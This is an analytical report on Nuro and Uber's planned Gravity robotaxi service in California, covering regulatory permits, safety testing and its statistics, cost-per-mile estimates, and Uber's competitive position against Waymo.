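The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself on California's public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it and charge them. A company needs the DMV's approval before the CPUC's, according to *Track 1A Decision*, a proposed decision by CPUC commissioner Baker (2026).

The table lists the permits in the order in which Nuro is likely to need them.

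| Permit | Regulator | What it allows | Nuro's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Road tests with a safety operator, anywhere in the state | Held |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Road tests with no operator | Held for the Gravity since April |
| Drivered Pilot | CPUC | Free rides with a safety operator | Held; announced on 8 May |
| Driverless Pilot | CPUC | Free rides with no operator | None announced |
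| Deployment | DMV | Commercial use outside testing | Held, but apparently only for slow delivery vehicles |
| Driverless Deployment | CPUC | Paid rides with no operator | None announced |

In the autumn, the DMV listed 26 companies with permits to test with a driver, six with permits to test without one, and four with deployment permits (California DMV, 2026). Uber was on none of the lists. Nuro also announced the CPUC permit as its own, so Uber's programme depends on Nuro's permits as well as its software.

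Nuro's driverless permit covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at all hours and at up to 45 mph, including in light rain and light to moderate fog. The DMV modified a permit that Nuro already had, according to TechCrunch's *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch*. In March 2025, Nuro's R3 delivery vehicle could already drive at 45 mph in four cities. The DMV has since added the Gravity and widened the area to the two counties.

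Under these limits, the cars could not use the freeways that connect the Bay Area's cities or enter San Francisco, where Waymo already sells rides. The launch is also due in the rainy season. Even Waymo, which has permission to drive in all weather, stopped its service in the area on 23 November because of the conditions, according to AiSeek.

### The permits Nuro still needs

Nuro already has a DMV deployment permit, but it has a speed limit of 25 to 35 mph and was on the DMV's list by March 2025, before Nuro had a Gravity to test. TechCrunch reported in May that Nuro still needed a deployment permit for the Uber launch. Nuro needs either a new permit or a change to the existing one.

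The DMV tightened the requirements on 28 April 2026. Under the new rules, a developer of cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also prepare a structured safety case covering the hardware, the software and how the company operates them. The DMV is introducing parts of the rules in stages, so some requirements may not yet apply to Nuro. Nuro might also get credit for earlier driverless miles.

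If Nuro does have to drive 50,000 new miles without an operator, the launch date depends partly on how many driverless cars it has, which is undisclosed. To finish by the end of January, it would need to average 735 miles a day from 24 November, which seven or eight cars could manage at 100 miles each. Two cars at that rate would take 250 days and finish months after the first quarter.

The company then needs a Driverless Deployment permit from the CPUC. It submits a formal request, CPUC staff review it and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote. The company must also have a plan for protecting passengers, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Opponents can challenge the decision in court, as they did after the commissioners approved Waymo's service in August 2023, though Waymo kept its approval.

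Ownership may be another complication, because the CPUC requires a passenger carrier to own or lease its vehicles. Nuro holds the permits so far, but Uber and its fleet partners will own the Gravity robotaxis. They could lease the cars to Nuro, or Uber could apply for its own permit. Baker's proposal, which needs a vote to take effect, would let staff approve exemptions for cars owned by a carrier's parent company. That would not help here, because Uber is only a shareholder in Nuro. The cars will also need commercial registration before they can earn fares. Companies can avoid this registration only during the pilot stage.

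With so many steps left, a paid driverless service by the end of March looks doubtful. The companies could open a more limited service to the public first. A Driverless Pilot permit would let them give free rides with no operator, as CPUC allowed the developer Cruise to do in the first such pilot. Or they could charge fares with an operator in the car, which Cruise and Waymo both received permission to do on 28 February 2022 (CPUC (2022)), though that also requires a DMV deployment permit. The companies could announce either service as a launch, but only a paid service without an operator would begin to test Uber's business plan.

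### What the regulators can do after granting a permit

The DMV's new rules are the most significant change since the agency first allowed driverless testing in April 2018, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026). Police can now issue a formal notice to a company whose car breaks a traffic law. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. If local officials close an area during an emergency, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out.

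The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed, area or permitted weather without cancelling its permit. AiSeek reported that California regulators recently ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of safety concerns. A serious fault could therefore shrink Nuro's service as well as delay it.

These duties will fall on whoever monitors the cars remotely. Nuro's staff do this during the tests, but Nuro expects Uber to take over monitoring and remote assistance once the public service opens, according to AiSeek. If so, Uber will have to train a team that meets the DMV's new standards for remote workers. It would be wise for that team to work during the employee rides, because tests with Nuro's experienced staff can't show how well Uber's team will do.

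### How Nuro decided to remove the operator

Faisal gives the most detailed account of Nuro's simulation, closed-course trials and supervised driving, though it is brief.

In simulation, an engineer can take one recorded crossing and vary the pedestrian's speed, the light and the position of a parked van. But simulated people and sensors behave as the engineers expect, so a success in simulation may not be repeated on the street.

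Nuro ran the Gravity with no operator on its closed course in Las Vegas. The trials included encounters with pedestrians and other road users who ignored the right of way. A track test uses the real brakes, tyres and sensors, so it can reveal a delay that a simulation leaves out. Nuro can also repeat a near-collision without endangering the public. But staff have to stage each event, which limits the number and variety of events Nuro can test.

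The supervised tests ran around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston for almost a year. They exposed the system to unplanned situations, while the operator could prevent a mistake from becoming a crash. When an operator intervenes, it is hard to tell what would have happened otherwise. Developers usually replay these interventions in simulation to find out, so this evidence also depends partly on the simulator.

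A safety case should bring all this together. In it, Nuro might claim, for example, that a car traveling at any speed up to 45 mph will stop for a person who steps out from behind a parked van. Nuro would then have to show how far away the sensors detect the person, how quickly the brakes respond, and what happens if a sensor fails at that moment. A reader could look for the weakest part of the argument.

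Nuro does not appear to have published a safety case for the Gravity. It also has not said how many simulated or closed-course tests the car failed, or what standard it had to meet before driving without an operator on board. The types of test are sensible and normal for the industry, but without the results, outsiders have to trust Nuro's judgement that the car was ready.

The cars in the driverless tests also have newer hardware and software than those in the previous phase, according to Kothari. If the changes were large, some of the supervised miles are evidence about an older system. Nuro would need to show that the upgrades did not introduce faults, perhaps by repeating its hardest tests.

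### What outsiders can check

The state's mileage figures do not yet cover the Gravity's autonomous tests. Every year the DMV publishes how far each company's test cars drove and how often they "disengaged", meaning that the safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another concern. The latest figures, in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), cover more than 9 million miles by all companies and end on 30 November 2025, just before the Gravity began to drive itself.

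Future figures will also leave out much of Nuro's work, including tests on the Las Vegas course and in Houston, because the reports exclude simulation, private roads and driving in other states.

The DMV planned to replace disengagements with several more specific measures:

- traffic violations for which police issued a notice
- failures of the driving system during tests with a safety driver
- occasions when a driverless car became stuck
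- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph
- crashes, reported in line with federal rules
- total miles driven.

These should be much more useful. The number of stuck cars, for instance, will show how often an empty Gravity blocks a road. The braking measure needs more careful interpretation. It counts slowdowns of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) in which the car brakes at more than roughly half the acceleration of gravity for half a second. It will include both justified emergency stops and needless ones, such as for a plastic bag, and it excludes streets with lower speed limits, where children are more likely to be playing.

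Companies must also report crashes involving automated driving to the federal regulator, NHTSA. These reports are public, but they do not include the total miles driven, so they cannot be used alone to calculate a crash rate. The DMV's new mileage figures should help fill this gap in California. Once Nuro carries passengers under its CPUC permit, CPUC will also require quarterly reports on that service.

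Nuro told Senator Markey that it had never been at fault in an incident, which does not rule out crashes that it blamed on someone else. News coverage of the driverless tests mentioned no crashes, but most of it appeared within a day of the announcement, so the lack of reported crashes is little evidence of a good record.

### Why disengagement counts are a poor comparison

The DMV says it does not design its disengagement reports for comparing companies. To see why, suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with safety operators.

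| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 50 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes that would have happened without the operator | 2 | 5 |

Company B's system is more dangerous, although it seems five times better by the usual measure. Company A may have told its operators to take over at the slightest doubt, while Company B's operators waited until a crash was close. The number of takeovers therefore depends on the operators' caution as well as the quality of the software.

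The choice of roads also distorts the count. A company can improve its count by driving on quiet suburban streets, even though it would learn more downtown. If investors or journalists treat the count as a score, operators may feel pressure to let the car continue when they should intervene. In Tempe, Uber's operator intervened too late to prevent a death. One late takeover like that would barely change a company's annual count.

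Nuro's own engineers can still learn from the disengagement rate. If the cars use the same routes and the operators follow the same instructions, a falling rate probably means the software has improved. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the routes and instructions have stayed the same.

### How many miles would show that the cars save lives?

Nuro's lack of deaths is almost no evidence about its fatality rate, because it had reported only 1.7 million autonomous miles by March 2026. People on American roads die at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, about 0.02 deaths would be expected over Nuro's miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 98% chance of causing none. A fleet ten times as dangerous would still have an 82% chance.

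Nuro would have to drive about 250 million miles without an operator or a death to show with 95% confidence, a common standard, that its death rate was below the human average of 1.2 per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the human death rate *r*, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death is *e*<sup>−*rm*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3, and dividing 3 by the human rate gives 250 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles.

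The table shows how long different fleets would take to drive 250 million miles. The times for the first three fleets are based on an assumed 200 miles per car per day.

| Fleet | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 100 cars, about the size of Nuro's test fleet | 34 years |
| 1,667 cars, one year's average share of the Gravity order | 2 years |
| 35,000 cars, the minimum order from Lucid | 5 weeks |
| Waymo, at 4 million driverless miles a week | 14 months |

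Nuro thus can't prove before the launch that its cars save lives, and no developer with a small fleet could. Gathering the evidence quickly would take thousands of cars on the road, which would already expose many people to the risk. Regulators therefore have to rely on safety cases and less direct measures at the start. The DMV's requirement of 50,000 driverless miles is useful for finding common faults, but it is one five-thousandth of the distance needed for such proof.

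The human average is also an imperfect standard because it includes drunk drivers, old cars and high-speed roads, while the Gravity is a new car that stays below 45 mph and avoids bad weather. A sober driver in the same car on the same streets would probably do much better than the average, so Nuro should have to beat a lower rate, which would take even more miles to show.

Less serious crashes can provide evidence sooner because they happen more often. If human drivers had one injury crash every million miles on comparable streets, Nuro would need only 3 million miles without one to show with the same confidence that its rate was lower. A hundred cars could drive that far in five months. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths, because a system might handle ordinary traffic well and still fail badly in a rare situation.

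## Whether stakes and fleets will pay for Uber

A Gravity robotaxi could lose money even if it drives safely and holds every permit. Uber and its fleet partners will have to pay for each car whether or not anyone rides in it, and Uber has also bought shares in both companies that supply the cars. Uber argues that its passengers and human drivers will make robotaxis more profitable on its network than on a developer's own app.

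### Uber's case

Demand for taxis rises and falls through the week, so a company that owns enough robotaxis for a Friday night has too many on a Monday night. Uber can instead buy only as many as it can keep busy most of the time and use human drivers for the other trips. Those drivers supply their own cars, so Uber doesn't pay for the cars while they're parked. Khosrowshahi tells investors that robotaxis on Uber make 30% more trips per day than those of standalone operators, according to Fintool.

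Human drivers can also shorten the wait for a ride. Uber's then chief financial officer argued that riders need a network with both human-driven and driverless cars, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*, a summary of a 2025 investor conference. Such a network helps in storms, for example. According to CleanTechnica (2026), Uber has complained that Waymo's cars sometimes go offline in bad weather.

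Uber is also looking for other ways to fill the cars. In a February 2026 statement, Uber said it offered robotaxis for advance booking in Phoenix and planned shared robotaxi rides with Volkswagen in Los Angeles. Advance bookings let a company position its cars early, and a shared ride can bring in two fares for little more than the cost of a single ride.

Using several suppliers should protect Uber if one of them fails or raises its prices. Lewistown Capital's *[$UBER] Uber Technologies*, an investment newsletter from July 2026, listed 12 partners besides Nuro and Nvidia that were testing robotaxis or close to doing so. Uber also thinks it has time to develop these partnerships. Uber (2026) told investors in August that robotaxis were making hundreds of thousands of trips a week, while its own platform was handling about 300 million.

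Buying shares in a supplier can keep it in business until its product is ready, and Uber expects early access to the product in return. The shares also give Uber some of the profit if driving systems turn out to be the most valuable part of the business. Suppose Uber's $500 million investment in Nuro would triple in value if Nuro succeeded and become worthless if it failed. Uber would break even on the shares, on average, if Nuro had a one-in-three chance of success. Uber could accept worse odds because Nuro's success would also give it a working robotaxi.

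### The case against

A developer with a good enough service may not need Uber's passengers. In Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026), Grayson Brulte, who writes a newsletter on self-driving vehicles, argues that Uber could lose its place in the business if Waymo and Tesla reach riders through their own networks. Waymo can afford to try. It had just raised $16 billion, compared with the $10 billion that Uber later said it would spend on robotaxis over several years.

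Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, made a similar argument from the riders' side in November 2026 with her "crapshoot" remark about booking through Uber. The complaint is fair, though Mawakana has an obvious interest in moving riders to Waymo's app. She also called the partnership "a really important part of our journey", according to Slashdot.

Uber intended to keep listing Waymo's cars for as long as the agreement lasts, EconoTimes reported, but that doesn't address the complaint. Uber's more general argument is a better reply: most people would rather have a human driver now than a robotaxi in 20 minutes. Uber could also let passengers choose to wait for a guaranteed robotaxi, which would satisfy Waymo's fans without making everyone else wait.

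Waymo was also unhappy with how Uber cleaned and routed its cars, according to CleanTechnica. The site quoted a report that a group of Waymo's cars blocked an entire cul-de-sac in Atlanta in May. The report's unnamed sources blamed Uber's dispatch system, not Waymo's driving software. Uber and its fleet partners will do the same jobs for the Gravity robotaxi, so these complaints matter more for Houston than the argument over which app to use.

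Owning the cars brings a different risk. In *Uber Earnings*, a note for the investment research company Morningstar, Szumski (2026) prefers "asset-light" partnerships, in which somebody else owns the cars, but thinks Waymo's solo launches make it more likely that Uber will have to finance robotaxis and hold them on its own balance sheet. If fleet partners buy the cars instead, they take on the risk, but will want a share of the fares.

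Uber presents its ownership of the cars as a way to get the market started. Its finance chief at the time said in late 2025 that Uber would use its balance sheet "early on" to establish the economics of the fleets, according to Platform Aeronaut. This plan is sensible if outside investors later buy the cars, but they will pay a good price only if the first fleets make money. Uber could therefore end up keeping the least profitable fleets.

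Uber's shareholdings can also lose value, and the weakest suppliers are the most likely to need its money. Uber's Lucid shares had lost about half their value by the time Lucid reported its first-quarter results. Uber could still benefit from a supplier whose shares fall, as long as the supplier delivers good cars. But if Lucid or Nuro failed, Uber would lose both its investment and the robotaxi.

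### What a robotaxi mile might cost

The price of the Gravity robotaxi is undisclosed. The passenger version starts at $81,750 without self-driving equipment, and Kothari pointed out that the robotaxi will need to stay busy to recover such a high price. The example below estimates how busy, using mostly assumed figures.

It assumes that the car works 350 days a year for four years and then has no resale value. It also assumes that the car makes 20 six-mile trips a day, or 120 paid miles, and drives another 80 miles without a passenger. That is ten miles of driving per trip, about what Waymo's figures for early 2026 imply.

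| Cost | Assumption | Dollars per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $80,000, the top of the range Khosrowshahi gave in August | 57 |
| Driving equipment | $20,000 | 14 |
| Finance | 8% a year on half the purchase price | 11 |
| Insurance | $10,500 a year | 30 |
| Cleaning and depot | $30 a day | 30 |
| Remote help | One assistant on duty for every 40 cars, at $40 an hour | 24 |
| Energy | 0.45 kWh per mile at 20 cents per kWh | 18 |
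| Repairs and tyres | 10 cents per mile | 20 |
| Nuro's fee | 30 cents per paid mile | 36 |
| Total, before rounding | | 241 |

A daily cost of $241 over 120 paid miles is $2.01 per paid mile. About $167 of the daily cost is fixed, so the cost per paid mile depends heavily on the number of trips. The next table varies the number of trips and the price of the car, including its equipment.

| Trips per day | $70,000 car | $100,000 car | $130,000 car |
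|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $2.59 | $2.93 | $3.28 |
| 20 | $1.80 | $2.01 | $2.21 |
| 28 | $1.46 | $1.61 | $1.76 |

Going from 20 trips a day to 28 saves 40 cents per paid mile on a $100,000 car. Cutting the car's price by $30,000 saves only 21 cents at 20 trips a day. This supports Uber's emphasis on keeping cars busy, but the table understates the costs of the busiest cars. At 28 trips a day, a Gravity would drive 392,000 miles in four years. If it wore out after 280,000 miles, its cost would be $1.78 per paid mile, and the saving would shrink to 23 cents.

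A rival whose cars make fewer trips could also compensate by buying cheaper cars. Under the same assumptions, a $50,000 car making 20 trips a day would cost $1.66 per paid mile, almost as little as a $100,000 Gravity making 28. Waymo aims to get its vehicle cost below $50,000, according to Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi*, and Baidu's RT6 costs $28,000 to $30,000. A delay to Uber's planned midsize robotaxi would therefore hurt its profits.

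Sacra estimated that a robotaxi costing less than $50,000 could return about 2.5 times its capital cost every year at 55% utilisation, presumably the share of time it carries passengers. That looks too high to be profit. In this example, a $50,000 car making 28 trips a day at $17 each would earn about $86,000 a year, or 1.7 times its price. Sacra may have left out some costs, and Waymo doesn't pay another company for its driving system.

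### When would a robotaxi beat a human driver?

The $17 fare comes from San Francisco, where the median ride-hailing trip cost $16.95, according to Gridwise. At that fare, the $100,000 Gravity in the example would break even at about 13 trips a day. It would lose about 60 cents per trip at 12 trips a day, earn about $5 per trip at 20, and earn more than $7 per trip at 28.

Uber already makes money from human drivers without buying a car, so a robotaxi that only breaks even would earn it less than a human driver does. Gridwise put the median platform fee, the ride-hailing company's cut, at $3.54 per trip nationwide in the second quarter of 2026. The example robotaxi would need just over 17 trips a day to earn that much per trip. In San Francisco, where the median fee was $1.64, about 14 trips a day would be enough.

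These thresholds look achievable, but small changes in the assumptions could raise them a lot:

- A $14 fare would reduce the profit at 20 trips a day from about $5 per trip to $2.
- One remote assistant for every ten cars, instead of every 40, would add $3.60 to the cost of each trip.
- Doubling Nuro's fee would add $1.80.

A low fare is a real possibility. Sacra's *Waymo trades fares for demand* estimated Waymo's annualised revenue at about $355 million as of February 2026, when Waymo was reporting 400,000 trips a week, or about $17 per ride. Sacra's figure of about 500,000 rides a week would give less than $14 per ride, but it doesn't match the date of the revenue estimate.

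Uber and its partners would together earn about $350 million a year from 10,000 of these cars if each made 20 trips a day, but would lose about $25 million a year if each made 12. Neither figure includes the cost of running the app, processing payments or attracting passengers.

The same example helps explain why Uber wants to keep its human drivers. Suppose a city needs 1,000 cars for three hours in the evening but only 400 for the rest of the day. Uber can use human drivers for the extra evening trips, but a company that relied only on robotaxis would need 600 more cars, with fixed costs of about $100,000 a day. If each car made two trips an hour during the busy period, each trip would have to bring in about $28 to cover those costs, before energy, repairs and Nuro's fee. The company could accept longer waits or charge more at busy times, or it could use the spare cars for deliveries, as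 Waymo does in Phoenix.

This advantage depends on enough drivers staying with Uber. If robotaxis take most of the steady daytime trips, some drivers may decide that working only a few busy hours isn't worth the trouble. Szumski says high fuel prices have contributed to driver shortages outside the United States. If the shortages continue, Uber may have to adopt robotaxis faster than it would like, which could reduce the profit on each trip.

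### Are robotaxis busier on Uber?

Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reports that Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week with 3,500 vehicles in June 2026, or about 20 trips per vehicle per day. Adding Uber's claimed 30% advantage gives 26 or 27, which is within the range Khosrowshahi reported for robotaxis on Uber.

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because Uber got its 30% from public data, perhaps by much the same division. Waymo's figures also probably cover cars out of service, and they include trips booked through Uber in Austin and Atlanta. Uber's cars may well be busier, but the public figures aren't enough to determine by how much.

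A proper test would compare identical cars in the same city on Uber's app and Waymo's own. Phoenix was the best place for this until Waymo took its cars off Uber's app there. That withdrawal suggests Uber's extra bookings weren't worth what they cost Waymo, at least in a city where Waymo already had many customers. Waymo had a stronger reason to give Uber part of the fare when it entered Austin. Sacra put Waymo's utilisation at about 35%, and Uber could raise it faster than a new local app could.

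Zoox's experience is limited evidence about Uber. Monthly users of Zoox's own app roughly doubled between January and June 2026, and its share of users among three robotaxi apps rose from 15% to a quarter, according to Apptopia. Apptopia linked this to several changes in late March, including the arrival of Zoox's cars on Uber in Las Vegas. But Zoox also quadrupled its San Francisco service area and opened to the public in Austin and Miami, and in August Khosrowshahi still described the Las Vegas launch on Uber as upcoming.

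Outside the United States, several successful developers use other companies' apps. The ranking that Axios reported put Waymo first, followed by the Chinese developers Apollo Go (Baidu's service), Pony.ai and WeRide. All three Chinese developers were running paid services abroad with Uber, Lyft, Bolt or Grab. A foreign developer has no local customers and may need help with regulators, so Uber is more useful to it than to Waymo in California.

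There is little evidence on waiting times. A mixed network should reduce waits at busy times, but a shorter average wait for any car doesn't mean a shorter wait for a robotaxi. Khosrowshahi acknowledged in August that robotaxis are, to some extent, slower than human drivers, so longer journeys may offset some of the time passengers save waiting.

The evidence on prices is better, though mostly limited to the Bay Area. New Market Pitch's *How's Waymo doing these days?* cites Obi's data on more than 94,000 simulated ride requests there and concludes that price is becoming less of an obstacle for Waymo. Simulated requests work well for comparing quotes for the same journey, but they don't show how many people would have accepted them.

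### Has Waymo taken Uber's passengers?

Waymo has won a large share of one city's market through its own app. It had 27% of the San Francisco market by June 2025, according to YipitData figures in The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). New Market Pitch, which also relied on reporting of YipitData's figures, wrote that Waymo had passed Lyft by value of bookings. That comparison covered only Waymo's operating zone in San Francisco, so it exaggerates Waymo's importance in the wider region, but it is still strong evidence against the idea that a robotaxi company needs an established network.

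But a lower share doesn't necessarily mean fewer trips for Uber. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate among people who had started using Waymo and people who never had. The Waymo users increased their total ride-hailing trips by 11%, which suggests many of their Waymo rides were additional.

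The study had only 268 Waymo users, and YipitData described them as unusually heavy early adopters. People who try a robotaxi may be travelling more anyway, so these users might have taken more Uber trips in 2026 if Waymo had not been available. Still, if Waymo were simply replacing Uber, its users' Uber trips should have fallen much faster than everyone else's.

Uber's own results are also encouraging. Krishnamurthy said in August that its trip growth in Los Angeles and San Francisco, two of Waymo's main markets, had "meaningfully outpaced" the rest of the country. This and YipitData's figures can both be true, because new riders can increase Uber's total trips while established riders take fewer. But Uber was using money it saved on insurance to attract business, particularly in California, so it paid for some of that growth.

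The Gridwise figures show how high that price may be. In five cities with robotaxis, the median platform fee fell from $2.61 per trip in early 2024 to $2.25 in the second quarter of 2026. The table shows how the fee changed as a share of what riders paid and which app they could use to book a Waymo.

| Place | App for booking a Waymo | Change in fee rate, second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 |
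|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Waymo's | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | Waymo's, and Uber's until May 2026 | −12.9% |
| Austin | Uber's only, from March 2025 | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | Uber's only, from June 2025 | −28.7% |
| San Francisco | Waymo's | −46.3% |
| United States | Depends on the city | +6.9% |

Competition from Waymo probably explains part of the fall in San Francisco, where the platforms' share of the fare dropped from 19.0% to 10.2%. It can't explain the differences between cities, because the share hardly changed in Los Angeles, where Waymo also has its own app. Atlanta had the second-largest fall even though passengers there could book a Waymo only through Uber. Local insurance costs and competition between Uber and Lyft may also have affected the platforms' share.

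These figures suggest that Uber is more at risk of lower profit per trip than of a collapse in the number of trips. They also strengthen the case for owning robotaxis, because if the fee from a human-driven trip in San Francisco stays below $2, a busy robotaxi doesn't have to earn much to do better. However, the same competition could also push down robotaxi fares.

### How investors have reacted

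Uber's shares fell by as much as 4.8% during the day in July when news of Waymo's independence broke, according to TTNews. The fall suggests that investors valued access to Waymo more than Uber's new freedom to bring other developers to Austin and Atlanta, though a one-day price change is weak evidence about profits several years away.

Szumski was more relaxed in November and still valued Uber at $76 a share, about 14% above the $66.61 price listed by ABC Bourse. Szumski considered the shares fairly valued because optimism about deliveries balanced uncertainty over how Uber would deploy robotaxis and what it would earn from them. Morningstar rated the uncertainty of its estimate "very high". The firm sells investment research, but Szumski owned no shares in the companies discussed.

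Lewistown Capital was more optimistic, arguing that several capable suppliers will arrive by the end of 2028 and leave Uber much less dependent on Waymo. The newsletter may benefit from a higher share price, since investment firms often own the companies they recommend. It also expected the Gravity to operate without safety operators throughout the Bay Area, except on highways, in the second half of 2026. By early December, Nuro was still only testing, in four cities. The delay doesn't refute the argument about 2028, but a few more would give Waymo time to sign up many of the riders Uber is counting on to fill its cars.
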